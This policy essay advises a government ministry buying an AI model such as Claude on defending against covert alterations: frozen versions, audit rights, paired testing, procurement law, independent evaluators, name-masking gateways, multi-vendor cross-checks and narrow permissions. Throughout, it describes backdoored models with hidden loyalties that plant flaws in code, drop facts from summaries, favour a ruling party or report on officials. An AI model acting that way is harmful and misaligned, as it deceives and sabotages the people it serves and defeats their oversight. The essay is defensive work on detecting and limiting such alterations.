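Conventional software often receives small patches, which reviewers can read line by line. A new version of Claude is a complete replacement, and even fine-tuning leaves no readable patch, so earlier audit findings do not apply to the new version. The vendor may also have learned from the previous audit what the buyer tests for, as Crypto AG's owners learned from each customer's complaint.

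Refusing all updates is a poor option because newer models are usually more capable and may resist tricks that work on the old one. The ministry needs to be able to delay an update until it has finished checking it, and to return to the previous version if something looks wrong. It could ask for five terms in the contract.

**Frozen versions.** The contract should identify the model by the hashes of its weights, system prompt and serving software, not by a product name, which the vendor could reuse for a different version. The vendor should keep the identified version available for a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, including some months after its successor is released. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the government has only the vendor's word that it is getting this version unless attestation or comparison with a reference copy supports the claim.

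The vendor might give 60 days' warning of an update, list every part that will change, and separately identify any changes made only for the ministry. Urgent security repairs to the serving software can't wait that long, so the contract should let the vendor install them quickly but forbid it to include new weights or a new system prompt in the same package.

Before installing a new version, the ministry can give it and the old version the same tasks and compare the results. If the old version leaves a flaw in 10% of its code for the cable system, the ministry would need to run about 680 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. It should hold back some tests for later rounds, since the vendor sees any test run on its servers. If a new version arrives every two months and testing takes three weeks, the ministry would spend more than a third of the year testing,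 so it might install only every second or third release.

When the buyer or an independent company runs the servers, an update cannot take effect until the buyer accepts it. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, the department already had this control over Claude. A ministry that uses a model on the vendor's own servers lacks this control.

**Audit rights.** The ministry should be able to appoint its own auditors and see the access logs, the data from any custom training done for it, and the results of the vendor's internal tests. The vendor's suppliers should have to cooperate too. If the vendor refuses, the ministry should be able to end the contract without a penalty and keep using the frozen version while it switches to a replacement.

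These terms work best against a careless vendor, a rogue employee or a company that fears losing the contract. They are weaker if the vendor's home government orders an alteration and forbids the vendor to mention it, because the vendor may then have to break the contract. A frozen copy on the ministry's own machines still protects against changes made after delivery. If a small state cannot get all five terms, control of the machines is probably the one to press for.

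### What procurement rules ask for

American rules provide several ways to exclude a supplier but much less guidance on how to check a model. Under the 2018 law, the head of an agency must state in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency can postpone this in urgent cases. The supplier then has 60 days to challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit. The law's definition of risk clearly covers a covert alteration, but none of these steps requires the agency to test the product.

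The department had also cleared Anthropic to work on top secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and Claude held high-level government certifications for cloud security. Vetting a company and securing its cloud service make some attacks harder, but neither involves examining what a model has learned.

The White House budget office's memorandum of December 2025 tells agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model. The executive order behind it advises against demanding the model's weights where that can be avoided. These rules might help an agency notice an open political slant, but a vendor hiding a backdoor could still supply every document the agency asks for.

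The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluated Chinese models for security flaws and political bias. It also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI for federal buyers. This could be useful because one technically strong team could test a model for many agencies. To find targeted alterations, the team would have to test with each agency's own names and projects, and check that every agency receives the version it tested.

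Excluding a vendor can also leave open the most worrying route, which is code that contractors write with its model. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary of the California case, government lawyers told the court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. A model covertly altered to write flawed code could therefore do damage without running on the department's machines. A ministry should ask contractors which models they use to write code, and require that code to get the same review as its own.

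European law handles exclusion differently. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the fight "could not take this shape" in Europe. The European Union's general procurement rules list the grounds on which a public buyer can exclude a company, and usually let the company show that it has become reliable again. The EU's 2009 defence procurement directive is less generous to bidders. It lets a government reject a bidder, even on secret evidence, if the bidder lacks the reliability needed to rule out risks to national security. A European defence ministry could therefore also turn away a vendor it distrusted, but it would only be excluding the vendor from a particular contract, without publicly branding it a threat.

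British inspectors examined Huawei's products for about ten years before the government ordered the company's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks. By contrast, Michael's memo is dated one working day after Hegseth announced the designation.

### When the tester answers to the customer

A government body that tests models for hidden loyalties needs early access to them, knowledge of how loyalties escape detection, and influence over vendors. The same body, or officials above it, could use all three to get a loyalty inserted. A president or prime minister might want a model that quietly favours the governing party, or reports on officials who use it to plan an investigation. If the only official tester answers to that leader, it could approve such a model, and the rest of the government would rely on its approval.

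A foreign buyer who suspects that a model was altered to benefit the American government can hardly treat approval from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as neutral. The centre is part of NIST, which issued the Dual_EC standard, and the NSA designed weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines. This history gives some reason for concern, though it does not mean the centre would cooperate in anything similar.

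The Anthropic case shows a milder conflict of interest. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one from Michael, who was bargaining with the company at the time. He said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but Lin found that nobody had amended the rules. There is no evidence that the department asked Anthropic for a hidden loyalty, and its demand for fewer restrictions was public. But it threatened to cut the company off from much of its business within three days, and a vendor facing a secret demand could come under the same pressure.

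One proposed remedy is an evaluator outside the executive branch. In the United States it could answer to Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does when it audits federal spending. The evaluator would receive the same weights that agencies use, compare hashes to confirm that they match, and test whether the model treats the president's allies and opponents alike. It would report to senior members of both parties so that neither could easily suppress the results.

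There are serious arguments against an evaluator that answers to Congress. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so such an evaluator could probably publish a warning but not block a purchase. It would need secret project names to test for a trigger aimed at the Department of War, and the executive could refuse to supply them. Few people have the necessary skills, and a second team would compete for them. That team would also hold another copy of the weights that thieves could target. Legislators also have political interests of their own, particularly when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

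These objections are much weaker if an outside body has the right to repeat the work of the executive's testers rather than replace them. The executive's team could use classified material, while the outside body could look for loyalties to the executive itself, largely using public names. A vendor under pressure would then have to hide a loyalty from two examiners with different employers.

The ministry has a similar choice at home. Its country's intelligence service may have the best experts but may prefer to keep a flaw secret for its own use. The ministry should at least have its own right to the full findings, and preferably a university or independent laboratory that can repeat the tests.

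### Reducing what an undetected alteration can do

The ministry should also plan for the possibility that a check misses an alteration. It can make an alteration less useful to the attacker even without knowing whether one exists.

If a government uses several vendors, an altered model's output rarely goes unchecked. One vendor's model could write code for the cable system, another's could look for flaws, and an engineer could review the result. If the second model catches 60% of planted flaws and the engineer catches half of the rest, one flaw in five would still get through. The true figure could be worse, because both reviewers may miss a flaw disguised as an ordinary mistake. For a briefing, two models could each list the important facts in the same documents, and an analyst could look up every fact that appears on only one list. The vendors need to be separate, because two companies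 subject to the same government, or two products built on the same base model, could share an alteration.

A targeted alteration also needs some way to recognise its target. The ministry could send requests through a gateway, a program that replaces the names of people, projects and systems with neutral labels and restores them in the answer. Several departments could share one account so that the vendor can't tell which of them is asking. The gateway could occasionally send a request both with and without the real names, so that everyday work also provides paired tests. These measures don't hide everything. A request about a fishing dispute between two countries points to one of two foreign ministries, and a vendor that supplies a special government version of a model already knows what kind of customer will use it. Removing too much context also makes the answers worse.

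Narrow permissions limit what a model can do even if it recognises the ministry. The model that writes code for the cable system can work on a copy that contains no passwords or real cables, with no internet connection, and only a person should be able to move its code into the live system. The model that summarises reports needs access only to the documents for one briefing, and it does not need to send email. Narrow permissions matter most for secret loyalties, because a model that decides when to act can do more harm the more it can reach. Permissions cannot stop a model from leaving a sentence out of a summary, so analysts working on an important negotiation should still read the original documents. Monitoring a model while it is in use can catch some harmful actions that these measures miss.

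These measures take time and remove some of the convenience the ministry bought the model for. The ministry could apply all of them to the cable system and current negotiations, and use far lighter ones for translating press releases.
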